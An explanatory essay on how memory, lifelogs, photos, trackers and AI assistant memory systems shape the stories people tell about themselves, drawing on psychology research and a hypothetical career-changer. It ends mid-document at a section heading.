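# How AI Memory and Lifelogs Shape the Stories People Tell About Themselves

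## How a person makes a story of their life, and where records come in

A self-narrative is the story a person tells, to themselves or to others, about who they are and how they became that person. People build it mainly from autobiographical memory, which is their memory of the events and facts of their own lives. They have long supplemented that memory with records such as diaries, letters and photographs. Phones and wearable sensors now add records automatically, such as step counts and sleep logs. Many AI assistants also carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, a feature called assistant memory.

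Psychologists have studied life stories since the 1980s, and a lot of research covers how people recall their past. Much less is known about how the newer records affect these stories. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, describes findings on AI and the self as scattered across subfields that share few terms.

### Facts, interpretations and stories

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler distinguishes self-knowledge, self-understanding and self-narrative. Self-knowledge is factual information about oneself. Self-understanding is how a person interprets those facts, their own actions and their sense of who they are. A self-narrative is a story about who one is and who one is becoming.

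Osler mentions that she quit a secure job in law to pursue philosophy. Nadia, a hypothetical woman who made a similar change, resigned from a law firm at thirty-five and now teaches philosophy in a school. Her self-knowledge includes the facts that she worked at the firm for nine years and took a large pay cut. Her self-understanding includes her reason for leaving, which she believes is that she had stopped caring about the work, though she could be wrong. Her self-narrative is larger than either. In it, she is someone who wanted to teach from the age of seventeen, let other people talk her out of it, and found the nerve late.

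The three depend on each other. Nadia needs facts to build her story, but the story also affects which facts she looks for. A person who thinks of herself as a late starter will easily remember the years she wasted.

### Themes and turning points

The usual term in psychology is narrative identity. McAdams and McLean (2013), in *Narrative Identity*, define it as an internalized and evolving life story that joins the reconstructed past to an imagined future and so gives a life some unity and purpose. Dan McAdams proposed in 1985 that people begin to build such a story in late adolescence and early adulthood. The facts constrain it only loosely: in McAdams's account, people select from their experience and use imagination to construe both what happened and what is to come. (The philosopher Marya Schechtman makes the stronger claim, which other philosophers dispute, that living by such a story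 is what makes a person's identity.)

Making a story out of events takes some reasoning. At the smallest scale, a person connects one event to a trait. *With a little help from my friends?*, a study of adolescents, calls this a self-event connection and gives the example of a student who explains a failed test by saying that they always put off studying. The story of a whole life needs what McAdams and McLean, following earlier work by Habermas and Bluck, call causal coherence (a convincing account of how early events led to later ones) and thematic coherence (a theme that connects the events). Both increase between late childhood and the end of adolescence.

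Researchers study life stories by asking people to narrate scenes or periods from their lives and then coding the transcripts for themes. The table gives five of the codes that McAdams and McLean list, each with an invented line from Nadia.

| Theme | What coders look for | How Nadia might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The teller changes their own life through effort or mastery | "I planned it for two years and I did it." |
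| Communion | Love, friendship, belonging | "My sister and my old teacher got me through." |
| Redemption | A bad event leads to a good outcome | "Being so miserable there is what made me a teacher." |
| Contamination | A good event turns bad | "I made partner, and that was when it all went sour." |
| Meaning making | The teller draws a lesson from the event | "I learned that I can't work for people I don't respect." |

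All five lines could be true of the same resignation. People seem especially likely to use the redemptive form for turning points, the episodes they pick out as having changed them. In *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults*, most of the young participants in both countries included at least some redemption in their accounts, though the British sample was small.

People who tell their lives this way also tend to report better well-being. The direction of cause matters, because anything that changes the story has more consequences if the story improves the life than if contented people simply tell happier stories. McAdams and McLean cite two studies that lean towards the story improving the life. Adler had psychotherapy patients write briefly about their treatment before each of at least twelve sessions, and found that agency in the writing rose before symptoms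 improved. Tavernier and Willoughby found that final-year high-school students who drew positive meaning from a difficult turning point had higher well-being, even after allowing for their well-being three years earlier. Neither study rules out a third factor that affects both the story and well-being, such as a good therapist, and McAdams and McLean call for considerably more research on the direction of cause.

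Listeners also shape the story. In experiments that McAdams and McLean describe, people told more elaborate personal stories to attentive listeners than to distracted ones, and when romantic partners agreed on what a shared memory meant, the teller was more likely to keep that meaning. *Who chooses your past?* (2026), a philosophical conference paper, gives the example of a wild weekend that is shameful when told to a priest and funny when told to a friend. It also claims that repetition entrenches one version, so someone who keeps describing a quarrel to a friend who dislikes their partner may come to recall that version first. The paper argues from cases and includes no measurements, but this claim is consistent with the finding about romantic partners.

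Life stories do show some stability over the years. In *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024) collected short whole-life stories from 172 people, aged 8 to 77, at four points over twelve years. For most of the themes they coded, people who ranked high relative to others had a moderate tendency to rank high again four and eight years later.

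### Why memory moves and a record mostly does not

People assemble memories rather than retrieve them intact, according to the self-memory system, a model the psychologist Martin Conway worked on for much of his career. Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000), in *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, describe memories as "transitory mental constructions". The stored material has three layers, with periods of life ("my years at the firm") at the broadest level, then general events (the Monday meetings), then fragments of particular experiences, often visual images. As Conway and Loveday (2015) explain in *Remembering, imagining, false memories & personal meanings*, a cue activates some of this material, the person uses what comes up to form a better cue, and the cycle repeats until the memory forms as a stable but temporary pattern across the layers.

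A person's current goals shape how their memories are put together. Conway calls these goals, along with the person's present picture of themselves, the working self. *The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004) argues that the working self has to satisfy two demands at once. The first is correspondence, which means that memory must match what happened closely enough to act on. Without it, a person who had just locked the front door would keep going back to lock it. The second is coherence, a sense of self that stays stable over years. Correspondence matters most over hours and days. Most memories of specific moments then disappear, and those that last increasingly serve coherence. A man who thinks of himself as practical rather than intellectual may remember university as mostly unhappy, and the specific memories of it that come to him most easily will be unhappy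 ones.

A career change matters in this model because it ends a set of goals. While Nadia worked at the firm, her time there was part of the present. Once she left, it became a distinct, finished period. Conway and colleagues suggest that people may not fully integrate their memories of a period until they have achieved or abandoned its goals.

*Understanding the relationship between self and memory through the IAM task* (Rathbone and Moulin, 2024) reviews the task that has produced the best-developed evidence for the working self. Participants typically write ten "I am" statements that they feel define them, choose four, and recall eight memories for each. Afterwards, they date the memories and say when each statement became part of who they are. Across three datasets with 3,592 memories, about 11% came from the year the identity emerged, 32% from the span between that point and five years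 later, and fewer than a fifth from before. The participants were 51 on average, so they had many other years to draw on. However, the question itself causes some of this clustering, since someone asked for memories of being a father will naturally think of a birth. Rathbone and Moulin also helped to invent the task they are reviewing.

A person can rebuild a memory at each recall, and tell the story differently, without altering what the brain has stored. There is evidence that recall can make a stored memory briefly open to change, but *Empathy-Mediated Narrative Reconstruction of Autobiographical Memory*, a recent review, stresses that this depends on conditions such as the memory's strength and age and how long the recall lasts.

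A photograph or dated note stays the same when its owner's goals change, so it can come to disagree with the owner's memory. It can correct that memory without changing the life story the memory supports. Conway and Loveday describe a man with a vivid, fond memory from when he was about four. His father was on the phone with his mother, who had just given birth to his brother, and kept the boy calm by asking him who was the first man on the moon. Decades later the man realized that his brother was born in 1968, a year before the first moon landing. Conway and Loveday class the memory as low in correspondence and high in coherence, or, in their phrase, "true to the self". The birth date disproves the scene as he remembers it, but it doesn't show that his father was unkind, so he could honestly keep "my father looked after me" in his life story.

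### Memory is not yet the story

Evidence about memory is therefore not yet evidence about self-narrative, because either can change without the other. Conway and colleagues note that people with amnesia after brain damage often keep their general knowledge of what they are like but lose the memories that go with it. Some evidence suggests that this self-knowledge then stops changing, so memory may matter more for revising a sense of self than for keeping one. Conway and colleagues also cite a study by Thorne, Cutting and Skaw, who interviewed young adults about important relationships twice over six months. Even when participants described different episodes the second time, the themes stayed moderately consistent.

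The story can also change while the memories stay the same. *Who chooses your past?* quotes adults who received an autism diagnosis late in life. They had taken old failures for faults of character, but came to see them far more forgivingly after the diagnosis, even though nobody had given them new facts about what they did at school.

An experiment in which looking at photographs improves recall of a holiday, or weakens recall of the parts nobody photographed, measures memory rather than self-narrative. To find out whether the self-narrative changed, researchers have to collect people's stories before and after and compare them. Rathbone and Moulin come closer to this by reporting that recalling memories can change how readily "I am" statements come to mind, but a list of such statements doesn't connect events into a story.

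### From an event to a story in five steps

In *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects* (2018), Richard Heersmink argues that lifelogs (largely automatic records of daily life), photos, diaries and souvenirs trigger autobiographical memories and sometimes form part of them. Before a record can do either, it has to exist, survive and come to the person's attention. We can divide this process into capture, retention, summarization, resurfacing and narration.

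Capture means making a trace, whether with a camera, a sensor, an app or by hand. Devices tend to record what can be counted. Cardiff University's *Narrative Devices* (2023) points out that being a patient friend leaves nothing to log. It adds that a step count may start a story rather than preserve one, since its author had no idea how far she walked each day until her phone began counting. Retention is what remains of the record later. Osler retells Robert Clowes's thought experiment about a man with early Alzheimer's who relies on an app for his favourite places in New York, until the free version stops keeping his list and recommends tourist sights instead.

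Summarization condenses many items into a short description, as when Spotify sorts its listeners into types like "The Early Adopter". Resurfacing brings a stored item back to someone's attention, whether or not they asked for it. In Osler's example, a phone sets years of family Christmas photos to sentimental music. The result suggests a loving family and leaves out the quarrels that nobody photographed. Narration is telling the story, and the listener may now be a chatbot. If the chatbot replies that the teller was brave, it adds a judgment she might not have reached alone. What she tells it may also become a new record, which returns her to the first step.

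Nadia, for example, often typed complaints about her workload to an AI assistant late at night during her last year at the law firm. On good days she had no reason to open it, and no device recorded the lunch at which a colleague told her she explained things better than anyone else in the building. When she left, the firm closed her email account, and she lost years of thank-you notes from trainees she had taught. The assistant still had her complaints, and from them it wrote a summary saying roughly that she left law because of burnout. It would have been just as true to say that she moved into teaching after years of training junior lawyers, but the evidence for that had never been recorded or was already lost.

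Two years later Nadia asks the assistant to help her write a short talk for pupils about choosing a career, and the draft opens with the burnout. If she keeps that opening, she tells a story of escape and recovery, which a coder would mark as redemption. If she had had the trainees' notes in front of her, she might have said that she had been a teacher all along and only changed employers, which would have made teaching the theme that connects her story. Or she may decide that "burnout" was never really the right word and cross it out. Nadia is an invented example, so her case shows where a person can choose between stories, but not how often real people accept the draft.

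## What gets recorded: wearable cameras, notes, trackers and chats

The burnout story in Nadia's draft talk began with what was recorded. She typed to the assistant on bad nights, so those nights went into the record. Other ways of recording a life have their own biases, mostly for practical reasons such as where a lens points, what a sensor can count or when a person feels like writing.

### The wish to keep everything

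In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk that would hold all of a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. Its owner could link any two items to build trails through the collection and follow them again years later. For decades afterward, people who wanted to record their whole lives mostly had to do it by hand. Robert Shields, an American diarist, wrote down what he was doing every five minutes from 1972 to 1997 and produced about 37 million words.

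Gordon Bell, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, came closest to building the memex. For his project MyLifeBits, he digitized his old papers and stored them with his emails, photographs and web pages. He aimed to record everything he read, wrote, said or saw, and he kept it all because he couldn't tell what he would need later. Xconomy's *Microsoft’s Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (2010) quotes him as saying that someday he would need to find at least one old item again.

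In a 2010 critique of total capture, Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker asked what lifelogs were supposed to help people do. They listed reliving an experience, reminiscing, retrieving a document, reflecting on patterns in one's past, and remembering to do things. According to Xconomy, they found little evidence that lifelogs helped with any of these. They also argued that no system can capture everything, so its builders still choose what it records when they choose its sensors. People also rarely look at what they keep. When owners of large digital collections picked out the things in their homes that held memories, fewer than 2% of their choices were digital, though the question may have favoured physical objects, since a hard drive is easy to overlook. A stored item is also only a cue. A photo of a lunch with friends may help its owner remember the lunch, or it may only let her infer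 that she was there.

Sellen and Whittaker wanted designers to record mainly what people most want to remember or are likely to forget. That seems right for finding documents. For life stories, Bell's argument is stronger than it looks, because people often learn only later what mattered. When Nadia's colleague praised her explanations over lunch, she wasn't a teacher yet and had no reason to save the remark. A recorder that ran all day would have caught it, but the remark would have been hard to find among nine years of office talk, and Nadia would have had to remember that someone made it before she could search for it.

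### Cameras that take their own pictures

Microsoft Research also built SenseCam, a wearable camera that takes pictures automatically. Laursen's *A Memorable Device* traces it to a plan for a "black box for the human body", which would log data that doctors might want after an accident. In 1999 the computer scientist Lyndsay Williams suggested adding a camera, so that wearers could also use it to find things like lost keys. SenseCam sits on the wearer's chest and takes still pictures through a wide-angle lens. An infrared sensor triggers a picture when somebody walks past, and a light sensor triggers one when the wearer changes rooms or steps outdoors. If neither has gone off for a while, a timer can trigger one. A typical day produces 2,000 to 3,000 images, or one every 20 to 30 seconds over sixteen waking hours.

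These triggers tend to go off when someone passes by or the wearer walks through a doorway. An hour of hard thinking at a desk produces a long run of pictures of the desk. The wearer appears only in mirrors, and the camera doesn't record sound or what the wearer thought or felt. Chris Moulin, who helped to invent the "I am" task, wore a SenseCam on a series of walks and looked through the pictures six months later. One picture reminded him which song had been playing on his iPod, which nobody else could have learned from the picture.

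SenseCam's users were mostly researchers and patients, but similar cameras later went on sale. The Center for Digital Ethics & Policy's *The Ethics of Lifelogging* (2016) describes one from the company Narrative that took a picture every 30 seconds. A camera on a timer records each part of the day in proportion to how long it lasted. A four-hour drive produces 480 pictures, but a marriage proposal that takes less than 30 seconds may not be photographed at all.

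### Photographs people take on purpose

Most people's visual record consists of pictures they chose to take, and they photograph some events more than others. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) point out in *Digital amnesia* that people are more likely to take photos at weddings and parties than at funerals or during divorces. Many photos also have little to do with remembering one's life. In *The cost of saving*, Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025) asked 306 students about the last six photos on their phones. The students said they had taken 31% of them as mementos, 20% for social reasons such as posting or sending them, and 19% to store information on the phone. Among screenshots, the share taken to store information was 31%.

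Taking a picture can also change what the photographer remembers, even if nobody looks at the picture afterward. In *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, Henkel (2013) took 27 students one at a time around a museum to see 30 objects. They looked at each object for 20 seconds and then either photographed it or kept looking for another 10 seconds. The next day they answered multiple-choice questions about details, such as what a Tang dynasty warrior had in his hands. They got 64% right for objects they had only looked at and 55% for objects they had photographed. When Henkel asked them to list what they had seen, photography made no difference.

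The students in the first experiment had spent less uninterrupted time looking at the objects they photographed, so in a second experiment Henkel gave 46 students 25 seconds to look at each object before taking any picture. They still did six percentage points worse on objects they photographed whole than on objects they only looked at. The loss disappeared when they zoomed in on one part of an object, and they remembered the rest of it as well as the part in the frame. But zooming in made them much worse at saying which room the object was in, with 45% of their answers correct, against 74% for objects they only looked at.

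Other psychologists have since run similar experiments with art on screens. In *Does Taking Photographs Impair Your Memory?*, Braun, Croes and colleagues (2024) had people take each photo by clicking an icon once, and found no memory impairment. The table shows how often people answered test questions correctly. The tests differed in difficulty, so scores are best compared within each row.

| Experiment | How people captured the art | Only looked | Captured |
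|---|---|---|---|
| Henkel, first experiment (27 people) | Camera, whole object | 64% | 55% |
| Henkel, second experiment (46) | Camera, whole object | 44% | 38% |
| Henkel, second experiment (46) | Camera, zoomed in on one part | 44% | 46% |
| Lurie and colleagues, second study (39) | Tablet camera | 76% | 63% |
| Lurie and colleagues, second study (39) | Screenshot on a computer | 76% | 54% |
| Fabrizio and colleagues, second experiment (69) | Screenshot on their own phone | 78% | 69.5% |
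| Braun and colleagues (107) | One click on an icon | 57% | 58% |

People tend to remember things less well after photographing them, and taking more pictures doesn't seem to help. In *Does taking multiple photos lead to a photo-taking-impairment effect?*, Soares and Storm (2022) had people photograph paintings once, five times or not at all. *Our memory is worse for things we've photographed* (Young, 2022) reports that memory was still worse even when people took five different photos of the same painting.

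Psychologists disagree about why taking a picture of an artwork makes people remember it less well. The most obvious explanation is distraction, since a person working a camera pays less attention to the art. But Lurie and colleagues found that screenshots impaired memory more than tablet photos did, although students spent about half as long taking them. Another explanation is offloading, in which people rely on the device to remember for them. If that were the cause, memory shouldn't suffer when people know the picture won't be kept. But Braun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Soares and Storm in which students deleted each photo right after taking it and still remembered those paintings less well than the ones they had only looked at.

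Soares and Storm proposed instead that taking a picture makes people disengage from what is in front of them. Braun and colleagues and Lurie and colleagues both take their results to fit this idea, but Braun's group expected the memory loss to disappear when capture takes almost no effort, while Lurie's group expected effort to make no difference. Until someone states the hypothesis more precisely, neither result supports it much. Braun and colleagues also had no ordinary camera condition for comparison, and they admit that participants may not have believed the click saved anything.

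If taking a screenshot saves mental effort, people might use that effort for something else. Fabrizio and colleagues looked for such a benefit in seven experiments with 892 students. Students who had taken screenshots did no better at mental arithmetic afterwards. When asked whether they had screenshotted or only viewed a picture, they were right about 54% of the time for the screenshotted ones, barely better than chance. The only benefit was a modest improvement in recalling a second set of art, and it appeared only with particular methods and very lenient scoring.

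Other studies, however, have found that taking photos can improve memory. Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Photographic Memory*, reasoned that people look harder at what they choose to photograph and should therefore remember it better. Braun and colleagues report that people who took photos on Barasch's virtual museum tour remembered more visual information than people who took none. Choice may not fully explain this, since students in a lecture study that Braun and colleagues also cite remembered slides better even when the experimenters told them which ones to photograph. Fabrizio and colleagues think the evidence on balance suggests that taking photos weakens memory. That seems fair for photos that people take on instruction, though much of the evidence comes from their own laboratory. The effect is less clear when people photograph their own lives.

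Wearable cameras may avoid the memory loss associated with taking photos. Braun and colleagues describe a campus tour study by Niforatos and colleagues in which people who took pictures with their phones remembered less, while people wearing an automatic camera did not. Binghamton University's *Digital amnesia* (2026) infers that the harm comes from the act of capturing rather than from knowing that a device is saving something. The tour is only one study, but it suggests that wearing a camera may not weaken a lifelogger's initial memory of the day.

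The phrase "digital amnesia" makes these effects sound worse than they are. McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* says that people with something to sell coined it. The experiments mostly test details of unfamiliar art, which sit at the bottom of Conway's model, and none tested whether people could tell the story of their visit. A student who forgets what the warrior was holding can still say that she went to the museum, who she went with and why it mattered to her.

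### Recording screens and conversations

Some recorders let the owner decide what to keep just after it happens. Kapture, a wristband described by the Center for Digital Ethics & Policy, listened continuously with a 60-second buffer, and the wearer tapped it to save what someone had just said. One of its founders had the idea because he wanted to remember something a friend said. This works well for song ideas and good jokes, which people know at once they want to keep. It would have saved the remark at Nadia's lunch only if she had felt within a minute that it mattered.

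Later products save more and rely on software to find the useful parts. Microsoft's Recall, which reached some Windows computers in April 2025, takes frequent screenshots and lets the user search them. Rewind did much the same on Macs and also recorded sound. Its makers then sold Limitless, a pendant that records conversations, until Meta bought the company in December 2025. The same year, Amazon bought the maker of Bee, a wristband that turns its wearer's conversations into summaries and reminders.

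A screen recorder can preserve a message that someone typed and then deleted, which no email archive would have. It can't show why they deleted it, or anything they did away from the computer. Microsoft's Recall skips private browsing in the browsers it supports, so it may miss a search about a lump or a divorce lawyer that could matter more to the story of that year than anything it kept. Audio recorders mostly capture talk, so if a man spends an afternoon sitting quietly with a sick friend, they record almost nothing to transcribe. A transcript of two brothers teasing each other may read like a fight because it leaves out their tone.

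### Trackers and the feeling of having understood

A step counter or sleep tracker leaves out far more than a camera does, yet its output looks more exact. In 2007 Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded the Quantified Self, a network with the slogan "self-knowledge through numbers" for people who track things like their diet, sleep and mood. Osler accepts that tracking can teach people things that are hard to learn otherwise. Women have logged their symptoms in apps, and the records helped them and their doctors recognize endometriosis, which often goes undiagnosed.

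But she also takes up a warning from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argued in 2021 that numbers can make people feel they understand something when they don't. Understanding often comes with a small "a-ha" of pleasure. People take that feeling as a sign that they fully understand the matter, so they grow more confident and stop investigating. But the feeling can also come without understanding, and then they stop too early.

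Quantified systems easily produce what Nguyen calls "an exaggerated sense of clarity". A sleep score of 62 is short, definite and easy to compare with yesterday's, but it doesn't record the crying baby or the argument before bed.

A tracker's score can distort a life story when it measures something other than what the person meant. Osler notes that people who call themselves bad sleepers may now hear the reply, "What does your Fitbit say?" The hours they slept are relevant, but they may have meant that they lie awake worrying about money. Osler suggests that hard-to-count qualities such as kindness and bravery could become less prominent in how people see themselves. Health apps can also draw attention to a person's steps and calories and away from their income or living conditions. And a target can replace what it was meant to measure, as when someone starts learning French for its own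 sake on Duolingo and ends up caring mainly about the app's daily praise.

Osler's examples make the risk plausible, but she doesn't measure how often it occurs, and none of this shows that numbers mislead people more than their own impressions do. Someone who is sure she never sleeps may also have stopped questioning that belief too early, and a month of tracker data could make her reconsider. The endometriosis cases are somewhat similar, since women could use their logs as evidence against doubt, including their own.

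### Notes a person writes

In personal knowledge tools such as Obsidian and Roam, people write and link notes, much as Bush imagined. These notes can include the writer's reasons, doubts and opinions, which a camera leaves out. Writing may also be better for memory than taking screenshots. Binghamton University recommends pen and paper because taking notes makes people organize the material and draw connections. It adds that writing something down doesn't always help, since someone who puts a friend's birthday in the calendar may then forget it.

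Notes leave out what the writer found too obvious, too dull or too painful to put down. Few people describe an ordinary Tuesday, though they may want to remember it twenty years later. People also write fewer notes in busy periods than in quiet ones, however important those periods are. Many collections fill up with copied articles, which show what interested the owner but not what she thought of it.

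A written note records the writer's interpretation along with the event. If Nadia had kept a work journal, she might have written that she lost a whole morning explaining limitation periods to the trainees. The entry would have recorded the teaching as an interruption to her real work. Years later she could reread it as an early sign of where she was heading, but a keyword search for "teaching" wouldn't find it, because she hadn't thought of it that way when she wrote it.

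### Chats with an assistant

People usually write to an assistant because they want help with something, such as a contract to check, a rash to identify or an email they are afraid to send. They may therefore write frankly about worries they never put in a diary, and never mention a marriage that is going well. They also shape their account to get a useful answer. Someone who wants help with a difficult manager describes what the manager did wrong and leaves out the two years in which they got along.

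Some of what a chat log records isn't about the user. A woman may ask about her neighbour's diabetes, draft a resignation letter for her son or invent a murderer for a novel, and unless she explains, little in the log distinguishes these from her own affairs. Logs also often leave out how things turned out. In March, a man asks for help with an angry letter to his brother. The two make up in June, but he has no reason to tell the assistant, so the letter remains the last entry about his brother.

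## What is kept and what is allowed to fade

A system's retention rule determines what stays in a record once it exists, including whether the assistant still has the angry letter to the brother three years after the quarrel. A system can keep everything, keep a fixed number of items, overwrite facts when they change, let items decay, or delete items when the user asks. Many systems combine these rules. The table shows what happens to the letter under each one, long after the brothers have made up.

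| Rule | What remains of the quarrel | Effect on a later story about the family |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The full letter and the chat around it | The quarrel looks unresolved, but the man can reread what made him angry |
| Keep a fixed number of items, dropping the oldest | Nothing, once enough newer items come in | The story loses its early chapters |
| Overwrite when facts change | A note that the brothers have fallen out, until he reports otherwise | Once he does, the quarrel may vanish as if it never happened |
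| Let items decay | The letter, for longer than a calmer message would last | Fierce or frequent topics crowd out quiet ones |
| Delete on request | Whatever he doesn't ask to remove | He can take the quarrel out, but only if he knows it is there |

A memory system with a fixed limit can also refuse new items once it is full, instead of dropping old ones. The record then stops on the day it filled up, and a woman who has since retired may find that it consists mostly of notes about her job.

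### When facts change

ChatGPT's saved memories, the short notes it has kept about users since April 2024, tend to go out of date. *Dreaming*, an OpenAI product announcement, describes a user who is back home in California and asks for takeaway food, but gets suggestions in Singapore because ChatGPT is still relying on a note from an old trip. The newer version uses a process called background synthesis to rewrite the assistant's picture of the user from many past conversations. Once the trip is over, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

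An assistant can work out from a calendar when a trip has ended, but not when two brothers forgave each other. Changing the trip to the past tense also keeps it in the record, whereas replacing one fact with another can remove part of a person's history. If "Nadia teaches philosophy" replaces "Nadia is a lawyer", the assistant has her current job right but has no record that she changed careers, because that would require keeping both facts.

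*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve open-source AI companion and assistant projects. Two of them, a companion called pulse and an assistant called GAIA, keep old facts alongside the ones that replaced them. The old entries could help someone tell a story about how they changed, provided that they or the assistant ever look at them. But a user who corrects a mistake may wrongly assume that it is gone.

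GAIA also separates lasting facts from temporary states, which expire. This works well for a cold, but a remark like "I'm exhausted by work" is harder to classify. It could describe a bad week or be an early sign that a career is ending, and often nobody can tell which at the time.

The prompts in pulse instead encourage change. If the companion's journal entry about the user has not changed for 30 days, the software prompts the language model to revise it, and after 90 days the prompt puts more emphasis on growth. Many people change little in three months, so these prompts could lead the model to describe a change that never happened. Feng and colleagues didn't run any of the software, so they don't know what such revisions look like in practice.

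### Letting memories fade

Ombre-Brain, another of the projects that Feng and colleagues inspected, is a memory component that developers can add to a companion to imitate the way memories fade. Each memory has ratings for importance, pleasantness and emotional intensity. The software scores the memory on its importance, its intensity, how many times the companion has recalled it and how long ago it last did so. When an ordinary memory's score falls low enough, the software archives it rather than erasing it. Memories labelled protected or permanent are treated separately.

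A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such a rule favours. Suppose a system halves a memory's score for every month it goes unused, restores the full score whenever it uses the memory, and archives anything below 10. Nadia's worst night at the law firm starts at 80 because she was so upset. If nobody brings it up again, its score falls to 40, 20 and then 10, and the system archives it in the fourth month. If she had mentioned her colleague's remark that she explained things well, it might have started at 20 and been archived in the second month. But Nadia complains about her workload every few weeks, and if the system retrieves the bad night each time, that memory never fades.

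People also tend to remember emotional events and ones they often think back on, and Feng and colleagues think this kind of decay can make a companion's recall feel natural. The resemblance is only partial because the software counts its own retrievals and has no access to the user's thoughts. If a widower remembers his wife every morning but never types about her, the score for the software's memories of her does not rise. Feng and colleagues also object that the formula decides what to keep when the user should. A detail someone wanted to keep may fade, while a moment they would rather forget persists because it was intense.

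Other formulas have their own biases. One component in the same study, mcp-memory-service, picks candidates for forgetting partly by age, quality and duplication. A hundred near-identical notes about Sunday lunch with someone's parents could easily look like duplicates, even though the repetition is the best evidence that the lunches mattered.

### Notes that outlive their conversations

A request to delete something doesn't always remove it, at least not at once. Leon, an open-source assistant, marks a record as deleted and purges it only after a retention period. Laws and court orders can also require a company to erase material or to keep it. Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memory that came from it, because the assistant writes a saved memory as a separate item during the conversation.

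Few users have much reason to suspect this. Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 people who had donated their ChatGPT data, and only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them. The true share may be higher, since a memory may not record that the user requested it. Garimella also used a language model to label the memories, in what he calls a first pass. Even so, most people who delete an embarrassing chat probably never asked ChatGPT to save anything.

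When a note outlasts the chat it came from, its context is lost. One memory in Garimella's collection recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. If that user deletes the chat, nobody can tell from the note whether a doctor had raised the possibility or the user was looking for an explanation after a terrible argument. The note then reads like a fact about the person, even though it may have recorded a passing fear.

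OpenAI's newer system draws on past chats, so if someone deletes a note but keeps the chat it came from, the assistant may pick up the same information again.

### The case for forgetting and the case for keeping

The best-known argument for letting records expire is in *Delete* (2009), by the internet scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. For most of history, he argues, people forgot by default because remembering took effort and money. Cheap storage and search reversed this, and permanent records now tie people to their past selves, in other people's eyes and in their own. He imagines a woman who is about to meet an old friend, looks through her email, and finds messages from a time when the friend treated her badly. She had let it go, but now she is angry again. He proposes that people set an expiry date for information when they save it.

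Osler summarizes the philosopher Anna Bortolan's case for keeping records. Depression tends to narrow the stories people tell about themselves, so that they keep the failures and leave out much else. Records from better times can support a sense of self that the person can't reach unaided. Osler's own example is someone in a bad spell who looks back through a mood tracker and sees that earlier spells typically passed within a few weeks, which gives her some reason to expect that this one will too. Deleting the entries after a few months could have removed that evidence.

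A depressed person might interpret old records negatively. A graduation photo, for example, could remind her of everything she hasn't done since. Bortolan replies that digital records often include other people's reactions, such as congratulations from friends, which make a negative interpretation harder to sustain. This helps only if she shared records of the good times and believes what her friends wrote.

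Osler also describes the reverse case, in which someone has kept diaries, artwork and mood records through many years of depression. When she starts to feel better, these records may make it harder for her to form a new story in which she is happy. Osler concludes that a more detailed and reliable record isn't always a better one to build a story on.

Both cases are imaginary, and they are compatible. The mood tracker helps because it covers recoveries as well as bad spells, while the long archive covers almost nothing except illness. The second woman may not need to destroy her archive. She might want it out of sight but available if a new doctor asks about her history, which is roughly how Ombre-Brain treats a faded memory. But a formula that favours emotional intensity could fail both women, because it would keep the worst days and archive the uneventful weeks that show the depression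 lifting.

Deletion on request also has a weakness, because a person who feels worthless may delete the photos and messages that contradict that belief. If Bortolan is right about what records can do, it should be hard to erase them permanently during a bad week.

### After a breakup

Studies of people going through a major change offer some evidence on these arguments. Sas and Whittaker's *Design for Forgetting* (2013) reports on interviews with 24 students, aged 23 on average, about a romantic breakup. Eighteen had broken up within the past year. The students showed the interviewers what they still had from the relationship and said what had helped or hindered them in moving on. They mentioned an average of 5.4 digital possessions and 1.4 physical ones, and photos made up 40% of the digital ones.

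Twelve students got rid of everything they could, often immediately. This spared them painful reminders, and one called it a symbolic fresh start. Some later regretted it. One student discarded the books and music an ex had recommended, then wanted them back because they had been an important part of the student's life.

Eight students kept everything. A few put it out of the way, in a hidden folder or on a USB stick, but several said that photos or gifts upset them or held them back. They also tended to remember only the good parts of the relationship. Some of the students who deleted everything pushed the good memories aside, often because they had ended the relationship and felt guilty about it.

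The remaining four stopped looking at the material for a while and later chose what to keep. One deleted emails and a phone number three weeks after the breakup but saved the photos to look at someday.

The experience of those who kept everything fits Mayer-Schönberger's argument, but trouble moving on may have led them to keep things, rather than the reverse. Keeping was more common among students whose partners had left them and among those less than six months past the breakup. Someone still hoping for a reconciliation has a reason to keep the photos, and would probably be slow to move on even without them.

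Sas and Whittaker suspect that choosing later what to keep works best, partly because it leaves room for a redemption story. Their example is a student who was glad to have met an ex and glad that they broke up. But elsewhere they quote the same student as someone who impulsively threw everything out. The example shows that a person can reach a redemptive story after a breakup, but not that careful selection helped.

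Complete deletion was rare. One student kept coming across stray emails on a computer they seldom used. Others could remove their names from friends' Facebook photos but couldn't delete the photos. *Digital possessions after a romantic break up* (Herron et al., 2016) likewise found that partners' digital lives become so interwoven that disconnecting is difficult. An AI assistant's memory is one more place to check for traces of an ex-partner. More than a quarter of the people in Garimella's collection had ChatGPT memories containing identifying information about someone else, and the stored memories included notes on ex-partners' behaviour.

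To prevent regret, Sas and Whittaker propose software that would gather everything about the relationship and let the owner lock it away for, say, a year before deciding whether to delete it. Leon also has a delay between a request and the final purge. Feng and colleagues worry that such delays may lead a user to think a record has gone when it is still in storage. Sas and Whittaker's software would avoid this problem because the owner chooses the delay.

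A delay might also give people time to mark the occasion. *Design for rituals of letting go* draws on interviews with ten psychotherapists whose patients had burned objects, buried them or placed them in water to cope with losses such as a divorce or a stillbirth. The therapists' impression from practice, not from a comparison of outcomes, was that deleting files doesn't bring the same release.

### During a gender transition

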